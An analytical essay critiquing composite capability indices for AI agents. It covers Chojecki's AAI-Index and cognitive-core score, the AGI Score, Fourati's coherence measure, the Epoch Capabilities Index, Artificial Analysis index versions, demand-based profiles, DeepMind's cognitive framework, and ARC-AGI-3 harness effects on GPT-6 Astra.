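Chojecki gives a second argument for his claim. He starts from the tractable instance, a formula he had already shown to be an AAI functional, replaces each task's utility with log π_x, and sets the dispersion and cost penalties to zero. He says the result is the geometric index, but it is only the logarithm of the index, because the final exponentiation is missing. For A and B with anchors of 0 and 1, the formula gives −0.539 and −0.511, while the index is 0.583 and 0.600.

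The index and its logarithm put any two agents in the same order, but their averages across batteries may not. An agent with an index of 0.9 on one battery and 0.1 on another averages 0.5, ahead of an agent with 0.4 on both, but the second agent has the higher average logarithm. Taking the logarithm would also change the rate of improvement κ, which the level gates depend on.

The substitution doesn't meet the conditions for the tractable instance either. The utility must depend on a single task's score and be steepest near that task's threshold, but π_x summarises a whole axis. Setting the dispersion penalty to zero is a less serious problem, because the geometric mean already penalises uneven results.

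### Jumps, floors and the size of small changes

Chojecki claims that the index is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in an agent's results can change its score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. His later argument for certifying agents from a limited number of batteries depends on this property. He reasons that each axis is built from operations that are Lipschitz, and he counts thresholding among them.

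Thresholding doesn't have this property. If each threshold is 0.55, an agent that averages 0.549 in every family has a Generality of 0, and one that averages 0.551 has a Generality of 1. The score changes 500 times as much as the averages, and this ratio has no upper limit because the two averages can be as close to the threshold as we like. Economic Throughput has a similar problem, since a tiny change in quality can turn many failures into passes.

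An evaluator can repair Generality by giving partial credit near the threshold. If credit rises in a straight line from 0 at an average of 0.50 to 1 at 0.60, averages of 0.549 and 0.551 earn 0.49 and 0.51, so credit changes by 10 times as much as the average. A narrower band would stay closer to the original definition but make credit change faster.

The logarithm causes trouble near zero, so the proof also needs every axis to stay above some positive floor. Chojecki attributes this floor to the paper that introduced the index, but that paper has none and lists the collapse to zero among the index's properties. The difference matters. With a floor of 0.01, an agent that scores 0 on one of ten equally weighted axes and 1 on the rest gets

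0.01^(1/10) = 0.63

instead of 0. With the default weights, the result is 0.50 if the missing ability is Self-Revision and 0.79 if it is Embodiment.

A lower floor lowers the score more when an ability is missing, but weakens the guarantee. The bound in the proof is inversely proportional to the floor, so an evaluator can't have both the collapse to zero and the guarantee. Lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the score with equal weights from 0.63 to 0.40 and makes the bound 100 times larger.

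### What survives of the claim

The AAI-Index as published is not an AAI functional, but the geometric mean is still usable in a simpler score. This score replaces the average pass rate p_k in each family k with 0.01 + 0.99p_k, so that no factor is zero, and takes the equally weighted geometric mean over the families. Raising any pass rate always raises the score, which a large variance penalty doesn't guarantee. Between two agents with the same average pass rate, the one with more even rates across families scores higher. Like the earlier formula based on pass rates, this score meets all four axioms if monotonicity and dispersion refer to passes.

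Without random variation, A's pass rates are 1 and 0, so it scores √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1, while B scores 1. The score is still not Lipschitz in the raw scores, because pass rates can jump. It also omits plan depth, self-revision and most of the other qualities the ten axes were designed to capture. Evaluators can report those separately, without needing weights or a common scale for tools and memory.

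### The index as a list of worst cases

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki redefines the AAI-Index. It is now a list of numbers, one for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or tool use. Each number is the agent's worst score over all the batteries in that family:

F_f(agent) = inf over batteries B in family f of F(agent, B)

Here inf means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when there are finitely many batteries. Combining the numbers into one score is optional. An agent reaches a level if it meets the threshold for every family and still does under controlled drift.

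Reporting a list of scores removes several of the objections. A list needs no weights, and a zero in one family can't cancel out the other families' scores. If every battery's score is Lipschitz with the same constant, the worst score is too. But a list often can't rank two agents. Suppose there is one battery per family, and agent A scores 0.85 and 0.40 while agent B scores 0.60 and 0.60. Neither agent scores higher in both families. Thresholds can still separate them. If a level requires 0.55 in both families, only B qualifies.

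Taking the minimum makes the score depend on which batteries belong to the family. Adding a battery can never raise the score, and a single battery whose tests reject correct work could determine it. Random error also lowers the minimum. If an agent's true score is 0.70 on each of ten batteries and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measured score will be about 0.62 on average. An evaluator would have to correct for this or retest the agent on the batteries where it did worst.

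Rescaling is even more damaging. Chojecki allows the plain expected score as the measure F and counts rescaled batteries as equivalent. If a family includes every rescaled version of a battery, some version will push all imperfect scores as close to 0 as we like, so the worst case for both A and B is 0 in both families. The evaluator must either fix the scale or use a measure that rescaling can't change, such as the pass rate.

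The levels have also changed meaning. AAI-0 used to describe automation that runs scripted work with almost no interruption, and now describes systems that need human oversight at every step. AAI-2 no longer requires self-improvement, and AAI-4 is now "a behavioural analogue of 'superintelligent' performance", which used to belong to AAI-5. κ now measures improvement per unit of time, so an agent that spends money twice as fast, with the same gain per dollar, would have twice the κ under the new definition but the same κ under the old one. Evaluators who report that an agent has reached AAI-2 therefore need to specify which definition they used.

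## Composite scores in use and what they assume

Nobody has published an AAI-Index for a real agent, but three other composite scores already rank commercial models: the AGI Score, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They differ in what they average, how their makers set the weights, whether strength in one area can offset weakness in another, and what happens to old results when the tests change.

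### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It scores systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten domains taken from CHC theory.

| Domain | An example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8 | 9 |
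| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid made-up facts | 4 | 4 |
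| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has its own internal weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 scored 7 points, losing half the points for induction and the one for adaptation.

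Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to favour breadth. But this makes the score depend on how the abilities are divided into domains, as it does with Chojecki's families of tasks. For example, CHC theorists long treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. If we merge those two domains and average their results, GPT-5 scores 61 across the nine domains that remain.

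The score also lets any strength offset any weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory storage scores 90, the same as a system that gets 90 per cent in every domain.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task for the AGI Score but no fixed battery, so anyone can test a system by hand using the best evaluations available at the time. This makes the test harder to train on and lets assessors replace items that have become too easy. But two assessors can choose different items and reach different totals, with no version number to identify which items were used.

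Hendrycks and colleagues still report scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page, so there are no official scores for 2026 models, including those that now lead the other two indices.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that existing measures of this kind miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The published profiles cover two models and no sample of adults. A real adult might score well below 100, since many well-educated adults can't evaluate an integral. The argument about measurement invariance also applies, because CHC theory groups abilities by how they correlate in people. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a profile that would indicate a medical disorder in a person.

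### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domain scores but rejects the arithmetic mean, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. The replacement is a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores s_i and an exponent p,

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores matter, until at minus infinity only the lowest one counts. In the four-task battery, agent A scored 0.85 on planning and 0.40 on tool use, while agent B scored 0.60 on both. A leads if p is above about 0.4, and B leads if it is lower.

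Fourati doesn't pick one value of p. The final score is the average of M_p over all values from −1 to 1:

½ ∫ M_p dp, for p from −1 to 1

A single domain score of zero would make M_p zero for every p at or below 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The results below use that floor and the latest profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5, with domain scores written as fractions. The last column shows the results for GPT-5 with a memory storage score of 30 per cent instead of 0, a change Fourati also tries.

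| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| p = 0.5 | 15 | 49 | 57 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 15 | 54 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 23 | 54 |

Fourati's own figures of 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5 are based on an earlier version of the AGI Score, which gave GPT-5 a total of 58.

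GPT-5's low score comes almost entirely from one zero and the floor value that replaces it. If GPT-5 scored 1 per cent on memory storage, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.1 points and its coherence score by 13, from 23 to 36. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no test of ordinary length can detect a success rate of one in a million. An evaluator who sees a model fail all of 100 tasks can only rule out pass rates above about 3 per cent. A floor of 1 per cent would be easier to defend, and would also give GPT-5 a score of 36. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 raises the score to 45, even with the original floor.

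The case for a strict average rests partly on psychometrics. Human abilities correlate, and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. Fourati also appeals to engineering, where the weakest component can limit a whole system. But a weak ability only limits work that depends on it. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics without any memory storage because solving a single problem doesn't require remembering the previous day's work, as a month-long project would. How far strengths can offset weaknesses therefore depends on the job, so no value of p is right for every job.

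Fourati also offers outside evidence. GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to 24 than to the arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on another hard reasoning test, close to its score of 7. These matches are weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. The makers of a puzzle set choose its difficulty, and an easier set would have matched the arithmetic mean.

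Applying the same averages inside the domains lowers the scores again. GPT-5's 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning becomes 19 with a weighted geometric mean of its five skills and 5 with an unweighted one, because it scored 0 on adaptation. Fourati takes this as a sign that the original domain scores are inflated. A strict average also penalises detailed testing, since a longer list of skills is more likely to include a zero. Fourati's more modest recommendation, that evaluators publish the arithmetic mean together with the whole curve of M_p, avoids most of these problems because it reveals an uneven profile without requiring agreement on a single penalty.

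### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful only for a few years or even months, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones pass nearly all of them. An average over a fixed set of benchmarks therefore can't follow progress for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead estimates each model's capability from whichever benchmarks it has taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that

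score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The equation has the form of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks.

Models and benchmarks can be placed on one scale if the models take overlapping sets of benchmarks. Suppose every α is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73 per cent on it, so its capability is 1. X also scores 50 per cent on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 1. Model Y has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 88 per cent, so its capability is 3. The analyst can compare X with Y and predict that Y would score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark.

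A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore use one benchmark, WinoGrande, to fix the zero and the unit. If the logistic curve is right, the index is then an interval scale in Stevens's sense, so differences between models are meaningful but ratios are not.

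Epoch AI converts the results to larger numbers for publication. On that scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023, and it led for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Astra's gain over GPT-5 is therefore about 70 per cent of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4. Astra's score is also about a third higher than GPT-4's, but that does not mean Astra is a third more capable.

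Each recorded score counts as one data point in this index, so a benchmark that many models have taken has more influence on the fit, although nobody assigned it a larger weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model had answered a new question. They suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks have no published results at that level. Choosing which benchmarks to include also affects the weighting, and Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

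A single capability score lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a specialist's score falls somewhere between its best and worst areas. The differences this hides appear as prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while on GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham found that two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to the capability that Ho and colleagues estimate. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", for a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

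A single capability score explained, on average, 81 per cent of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. Ho and colleagues also compared the score with METR's time horizon, fitting a line to about 60 per cent of the models and testing it on the rest. The score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is some evidence of validity, but newer models tend to be better on both measures, so a fairly high correlation was likely anyway.

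An analyst can use the interval scale to examine whether progress has sped up, which isn't possible with a benchmark that has a ceiling. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible changes for further study.

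Adding a benchmark slightly changes every estimate, including those of old models that nobody has retested. The difficulty of a new benchmark is especially uncertain while all models score near zero on it. Many of the scores also come from outside groups that used different scaffolds for different models, which adds error. Epoch AI warns that these groups often don't report the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Even so, old and new models stay on a common scale as long as enough of them share some benchmarks.

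### Version changes in the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an average of test results, using weights the firm chooses. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June with ten components. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight, at 20 per cent, and a measure of how well a model avoids making up answers had the smallest, at 4 per cent. By version 4.3, in September, the weights were 30 per cent for agent tasks, 20 for coding, 30 for general tests and 20 for scientific reasoning.

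As with the AGI Score, a gain on any test raises the index in proportion to that test's weight. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tie at 53 on version 4.3. Astra scores 59.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, and Fable 5.1 scores 52.0. The test has a weight of 10 per cent, so Astra's lead adds 0.7 points to its index score, which Fable 5.1 offsets with higher scores on other tests, such as scientific coding. The index score does not reflect cost, which Artificial Analysis reports separately as $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

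One component, AutomationBench-AA, is stricter within each task. It gives partial credit for the objectives an agent completes in simulated business software, but reduces the task's score to zero if the agent violates any guardrail. Astra scores 68.5 per cent under this rule, but completes every objective without a violation on only 41.6 per cent of the tasks. The benchmark then averages the task scores, so a good result on one task can make up for a violation on another.

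Three version changes within five weeks altered the scores of models that had not themselves changed.

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1) | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 (v4.1.1) | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (v4.1) | 50 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 (v4.1) | 26 |

Version 4.1.1 was a small patch that raised scores slightly, according to Artificial Analysis. Later changes were much larger, and 40 per cent of the weight in version 4.3 goes to tests, or new editions of tests, that version 4.1 did not include.

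Opus 5 led Astra by 63 to 61 on the old version but trails it by 51 to 53 on the new one, so equating can't fully link the old scores to the new ones. The two-point gaps may be partly noise, but noise is less likely to explain why Opus 5 dropped 12 points and Astra only 8. The versions weight different abilities, so they are different tests.

Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from version 4.2 of its index because the leading models were already scoring near the maximum. The test had made up 6 per cent of version 4.1, so a model that answered 95 per cent of its questions correctly got 5.7 index points that no longer distinguished it from its rivals. The firm also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20 to 40 per cent, to make the index harder to game. It had postponed changes to keep the index stable during several major launches.

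Keeping the old tests in an index like this preserves comparisons over time until all the leading models score near the maximum, while replacing them restores the differences between current models but breaks the comparison with earlier results. Someone who had read in VentureBeat that the best models scored 50 or below on January's version 4.0, and then saw 53 in September, might conclude that progress had almost stopped. Artificial Analysis reruns leading models on each version, so its current table is consistent, and a published score is usable if it includes the version number. The tests have since changed again. Version 5.0.1 has nine, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability weighted at 25 per cent each.

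### Profiles based on the demands of each question

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights across areas by reporting a profile, which gives a separate score for each area. Raschka's online gallery of models, for example, lists both the official Artificial Analysis total and the results for its four categories. But percentage scores in a profile still depend on how hard the questions in each category are.

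In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to remove that dependence by rating the questions first. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning, subject knowledge and attention, each rating a question from 0 (almost no demand) to above 5. A few rubrics cover features other than abilities that affect success, such as how easy the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the rubrics, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the battery as 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. With 18 ratings per question, that makes 289,944 ratings.

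To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand and find the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of questions at level 2 of reasoning, 50 per cent at level 3 and 10 per cent at level 4, and the questions are not difficult for it in any other way. It would score 90 per cent on a benchmark of level 2 questions and 10 per cent on one of level 4 questions, but its reasoning ability would be 3 in both cases.

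Zhou and colleagues object to charts that present a model's percentages on several benchmarks as its capabilities, because they argue that a number describes a capability only if the evaluator relates success to difficulty. By this standard, the AGI Score's domain scores measure performance rather than ability. Their profiles also don't depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas factor analysis can produce different factors from a different collection of models. One earlier factor analysis found three factors behind benchmark scores, and another found one.

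Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to show that benchmarks often make demands their makers did not intend. A model may fail a reasoning test, for example, because it lacks knowledge. After examining another 20 supposed reasoning tests, they concluded that researchers should ask how much a model can reason rather than whether it can.

To predict whether a language model will succeed on a new question, the researchers train a statistical model on that language model's past results. The statistical model takes the question's 18 demand levels and returns a probability of success. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the method, reports about 88 per cent accuracy for models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That figure needs a baseline, because always predicting success for a model with an 80 per cent pass rate would be right 80 per cent of the time. More usefully, the method outperformed predictors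 based directly on a question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data. A composite score can't show how likely a model is to succeed on a particular question, because it gives the same number for every question.

The profiles still rest on human judgement. People chose the 18 scales and wrote the descriptions of each level, and Zhou and colleagues accept that every such list reflects a culture. A language model used as a rater may also misjudge demands that it cannot meet itself. The battery consists of text questions, so a profile does not yet show how well an agent recovers from a mistake late in a long task.

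### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues use people as the reference instead of levels of demand. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

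An evaluator would first give the system private, independently checked tests of each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then take the same tests under the same conditions, including the same access to tools. Finally, the evaluator would report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

The framework has no overall score, so it needs no weights between faculties, and a high score in one can't offset a low score in another. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real work. But evaluators must still decide how to weight the tests within each faculty, since they combine the results before calculating a percentile. Burnell and colleagues suggest either a simple aggregate or an item response model, without choosing between them.

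A system's percentile within a fixed human reference population doesn't change when the test scores are rescaled. However, percentiles can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample. Changing the tests also requires a new human sample, which costs much more than running another model.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would match or outperform only about one person in a thousand on all ten. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be one in eleven. Everyone else would outperform the system in at least one faculty. Reaching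 the median in every faculty is therefore harder than matching a typical person, who usually has some weak areas.

Speed is one of the AGI Score's ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately across all the tests. They also prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use them together. They accept that a model therefore becomes more intelligent when someone gives it a better scaffold, which is awkward because we wouldn't say a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

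So far, the framework's only profiles are of three hypothetical systems. Good tests exist for some faculties, but there are large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

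## The cognitive core and the score restricted to it

A better scaffold can raise an agent's score without changing the model, so an evaluator who wants to measure the model has to exclude the scaffold's contribution. Chojecki proposes a score restricted to the agent's "cognitive core" and suggests that a small gap between this score and the full one indicates competence rather than scaffolding.

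It is easy to confuse three things that "core" could mean here:

- The scale paper's core is a list of six human abilities from CHC theory, and its core score is an equally weighted average over them.
- The moduli paper's core is the smallest body of information that settles which tasks in a battery an agent passed.
- A general factor, in the statistical sense, is a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between tests across a population of models.

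### Six abilities as a condition for AAI-3

The cognitive core covers six of the ten domains in the AGI Score: general knowledge, reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, and long-term memory retrieval. Chojecki leaves out mathematics, vision, hearing and speed. An agent can move up to AAI-3 only if its core score reaches a minimum, which he would set so that a typical well-educated adult scores about 1.

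He gives no results for real agents, but the published AGI Score profiles suggest that this gate is hard to pass. In those profiles, GPT-4 averages 0.33 over the six abilities and GPT-5 averages 0.57.

If the six abilities are scaled the way Chojecki recommends for his ten axes, a minimum average of 1 would exclude most well-educated adults. He recommends setting the upper anchor at or somewhat above the median for that group and counting anything higher as 1. With the anchor at the median, a person averages 1 only by reaching the median on all six abilities. If the abilities are normally distributed and each pair correlates at 0.5, only one well-educated adult in seven does that. A minimum of 0.9 would admit more people, but also an agent that scores 0.4 on memory storage and 1 on the other five abilities.

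Chojecki adds four separate minimums for promotion to AAI-2 or AAI-3. The agent must match the human median for the longest list it can keep updating in working memory and for the share of facts it recalls after a delay. At least 85 per cent of the items it retrieves must be correct when checked, and its hallucination rate must be no more than 5 per cent. Because he defines the hallucination rate as one minus the share of correct items, the last condition already requires 95 per cent of items to be correct, so the 85 per cent threshold has no effect. The delayed-recall test is a better safeguard against promoting an agent without long-term memory, which would fail the test however high its average score was.

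### The core as a list of passes and fails

The formal definition in the moduli paper starts from the space of all possible results on a battery. A cognitive core is a map from this space to a smaller one that still determines, for every task t, the value of

1{q(t) ≥ Q*(t)}

which is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The map must also be minimal, so it discards every detail that isn't needed for this purpose. What remains is the list of passes and fails.

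A battery with four tasks has 2⁴ = 16 possible lists of pass/fail results. In the battery with two planning tasks and two tool-use tasks, agent A always produces the list pass, pass, fail, fail, and agent B always passes all four tasks. If an agent's scores vary from run to run, the core contains the probability of each of the 16 lists.

The definition uses only the tasks and thresholds, although Chojecki calls this the core "of an agent relative to a battery". Every agent that takes the battery has the same 16 possible lists, and agents differ only in how often they produce each one. He also proves that the core is unique up to relabelling, which is unsurprising because a list of passes and fails holds the same information whether it is written with 1 and 0 or with P and F. The definition doesn't refer to knowledge, reasoning or memory, so the cognitive core for a battery of web forms is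 a list of the forms the agent filled in well enough.

Chojecki asserts without proof that the score over six human abilities "corresponds to" a score on the formal core. In general, this is false. Suppose two agents differ only in their scores on a working-memory task, 0.6 and 1, and the threshold is 0.55. Both pass, so the formal core treats them alike, but their averages over the six abilities differ. An evaluator could calculate the six-ability score from the formal core by scoring each ability as a pass rate, but the core would still also contain the results of every web-form and delivery-scheduling task in the battery.

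He also suggests that an agent has transferable skills if its core is low-dimensional but still reconstructs the passes and fails across families. The formal core reconstructs them by definition for every agent, and its size depends on the battery. Ten tasks give 1,024 possible lists of passes and fails, whether the agent has general skills or has memorised ten answers. The suggestion makes more sense for a statistical model, such as one from item response theory. If one or two ability scores per agent predict most of the passes and fails, the results have a simple structure, but finding it requires data from many agents.

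### Refilling the missing detail

A score functional needs the whole agent representation, and the core has discarded most of it. Chojecki puts something back with a lift, a rule that turns the probabilities of the lists into a full distribution without changing how often each list occurs. The core score is the full scoring formula applied to the result:

core score = Φ(L(core distribution))

where L is the lift and Φ is the formula for the full score.

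Many lifts are possible, and Chojecki usually chooses the one with maximum entropy because it adds as little information as possible. If we know only that a score lies within a range, maximum entropy spreads the probability evenly over that range. With a threshold of 0.55, passing scores are spread evenly from 0.55 to 1, with an average of 0.775, and failing scores from 0 to 0.55, with an average of 0.275.

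Let the full score be the mean over the four tasks, with no penalty for dispersion or cost. A's core score is then the mean of 0.775, 0.775, 0.275 and 0.275.

| | Tasks passed | Full score | Core score | Full minus core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.100 |
| Agent B | 4 | 0.600 | 0.775 | −0.175 |

The order of the agents reverses, and B's core score is higher than its full score. B passes every task by only 0.05, but the lift replaces each of those narrow passes with an average pass.

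In this simple case, the core score is half the threshold plus half the pass rate (0.275 + 0.25 for A, 0.275 + 0.5 for B). It therefore ranks agents as their pass rates do, but it is harder to interpret. An agent that fails every task still scores 0.275. If the evaluator raises every threshold to 0.6, A still passes two tasks and B still passes four, but both core scores rise by 0.025 because a pass now requires better work.

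Rescaling the scores can also change the core score while leaving the formal core the same. In the equivalent battery that takes square roots of the planning scores, maximum entropy spreads passing planning scores evenly from 0.742 to 1, which raises A's core score to 0.573 and B's to 0.823.

Resources cause a different problem, because time and cost have no upper limit. Any probability distribution over possible costs could be spread more widely, so none has the maximum entropy. The evaluator therefore has to supply an average or a cap. If the score includes a cost penalty, the core score then penalises the agent for an assumed cost rather than its actual cost.

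### When the core score is at most the full score

Chojecki proves that the core score cannot exceed the full score if the agent's actual results dominate the lifted ones in the sense of restricted monotonicity. This means that the actual results have no lower quality and no higher dispersion or cost than the lifted ones.

For an agent whose scores never vary, the condition on quality requires each pass to score at least 0.775 and each fail at least 0.275, the averages that the lift assigns. A's scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 meet it. A's family means (0.85 and 0.40) are also closer together than those of the lifted version (0.775 and 0.275), so A meets the whole condition if its cost is no higher. B's scores of 0.6 fall short of 0.775, so the result does not apply to B.

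The proof is sound because it applies the axiom directly, but the term "minimal continuation" may mislead. In the moduli paper, a continuation is any score for full batteries that agrees with the core score on lifted distributions. Chojecki calls the one that uses only core information minimal, but B's results show that it need not be the smallest.

He then splits any continuation into two parts:

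Φ = core score + F

F is defined as the full score minus the core score, so the equation holds by definition. For A the equation is 0.625 = 0.525 + 0.100, and for B it is 0.600 = 0.775 − 0.175. Chojecki says his approach isolates "interface artifacts" from "core capability", but no step in the proof connects F to an interface. B's F of −0.175 comes from passing narrowly, and it would be the same whether the model had a simple scaffold or an elaborate one.

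Chojecki also builds new scores by adding extra terms to the core score. Each term must average zero for any given set of passes and fails, and must stay the same under every allowed change to the battery. If those changes include rescaling, almost no such terms exist. A rescaling can move a failing score from 0.3 to 0.5 while the threshold stays at 0.55, so the term must have the same value for both scores. Apart from special cases such as a score of exactly 0, the term can then depend only on the passes and fails, so it averages zero only if it is always zero. The construction therefore works only if the evaluator fixes the scoring scale.

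### Why a small gap does not show competence

Suppose a model in a basic scaffold scores 0.275 on all four tasks. Its developer adds a file for notes and a routine that checks the work, and all four scores rise to 0.775. The gap between the core score and the full score is zero both before and after the change, although the scaffold accounts for the whole improvement.

A large gap can also occur without help from a scaffold. A model that scores 1 on every task in the basic scaffold has a core score of 0.775, and its gap of 0.225 is larger than A's or B's.

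A useful scaffold helps an agent pass tests it would otherwise fail. The core includes those passes, so restricting the score to the core cannot remove the scaffold's contribution. The gap reflects how far the scores lie from the middle of the passing and failing ranges.

The claim still fails with a better score functional. The lift leaves every pass rate unchanged, so the formula based on pass rates that meets all four axioms gives the same result before and after the lift, apart from cost. Under that formula, the gap is zero for every agent, however much its scaffold contributes.

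Running the same model with different scaffolds would test the effect of scaffolding directly. Chojecki's plan for the battery already includes a small version of this test, in which evaluators would measure an agent's recall after one day and after seven days, with and without tools. He also recommends reporting the six cognitive abilities alongside the axes for autonomous work, and flagging agents that use tools well but have weak memory. Both proposals would show more about scaffolding than the gap does.

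### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The clearest recent comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover how each game works and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who solved the same levels.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

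| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

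With the Provider Adapter, the same model's best score on the same games rises from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. The Provider Adapter also costs less at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, it ran about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

We can't remove the harness's effect from Astra's score by subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect varies with reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. Reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there are already close to 100.

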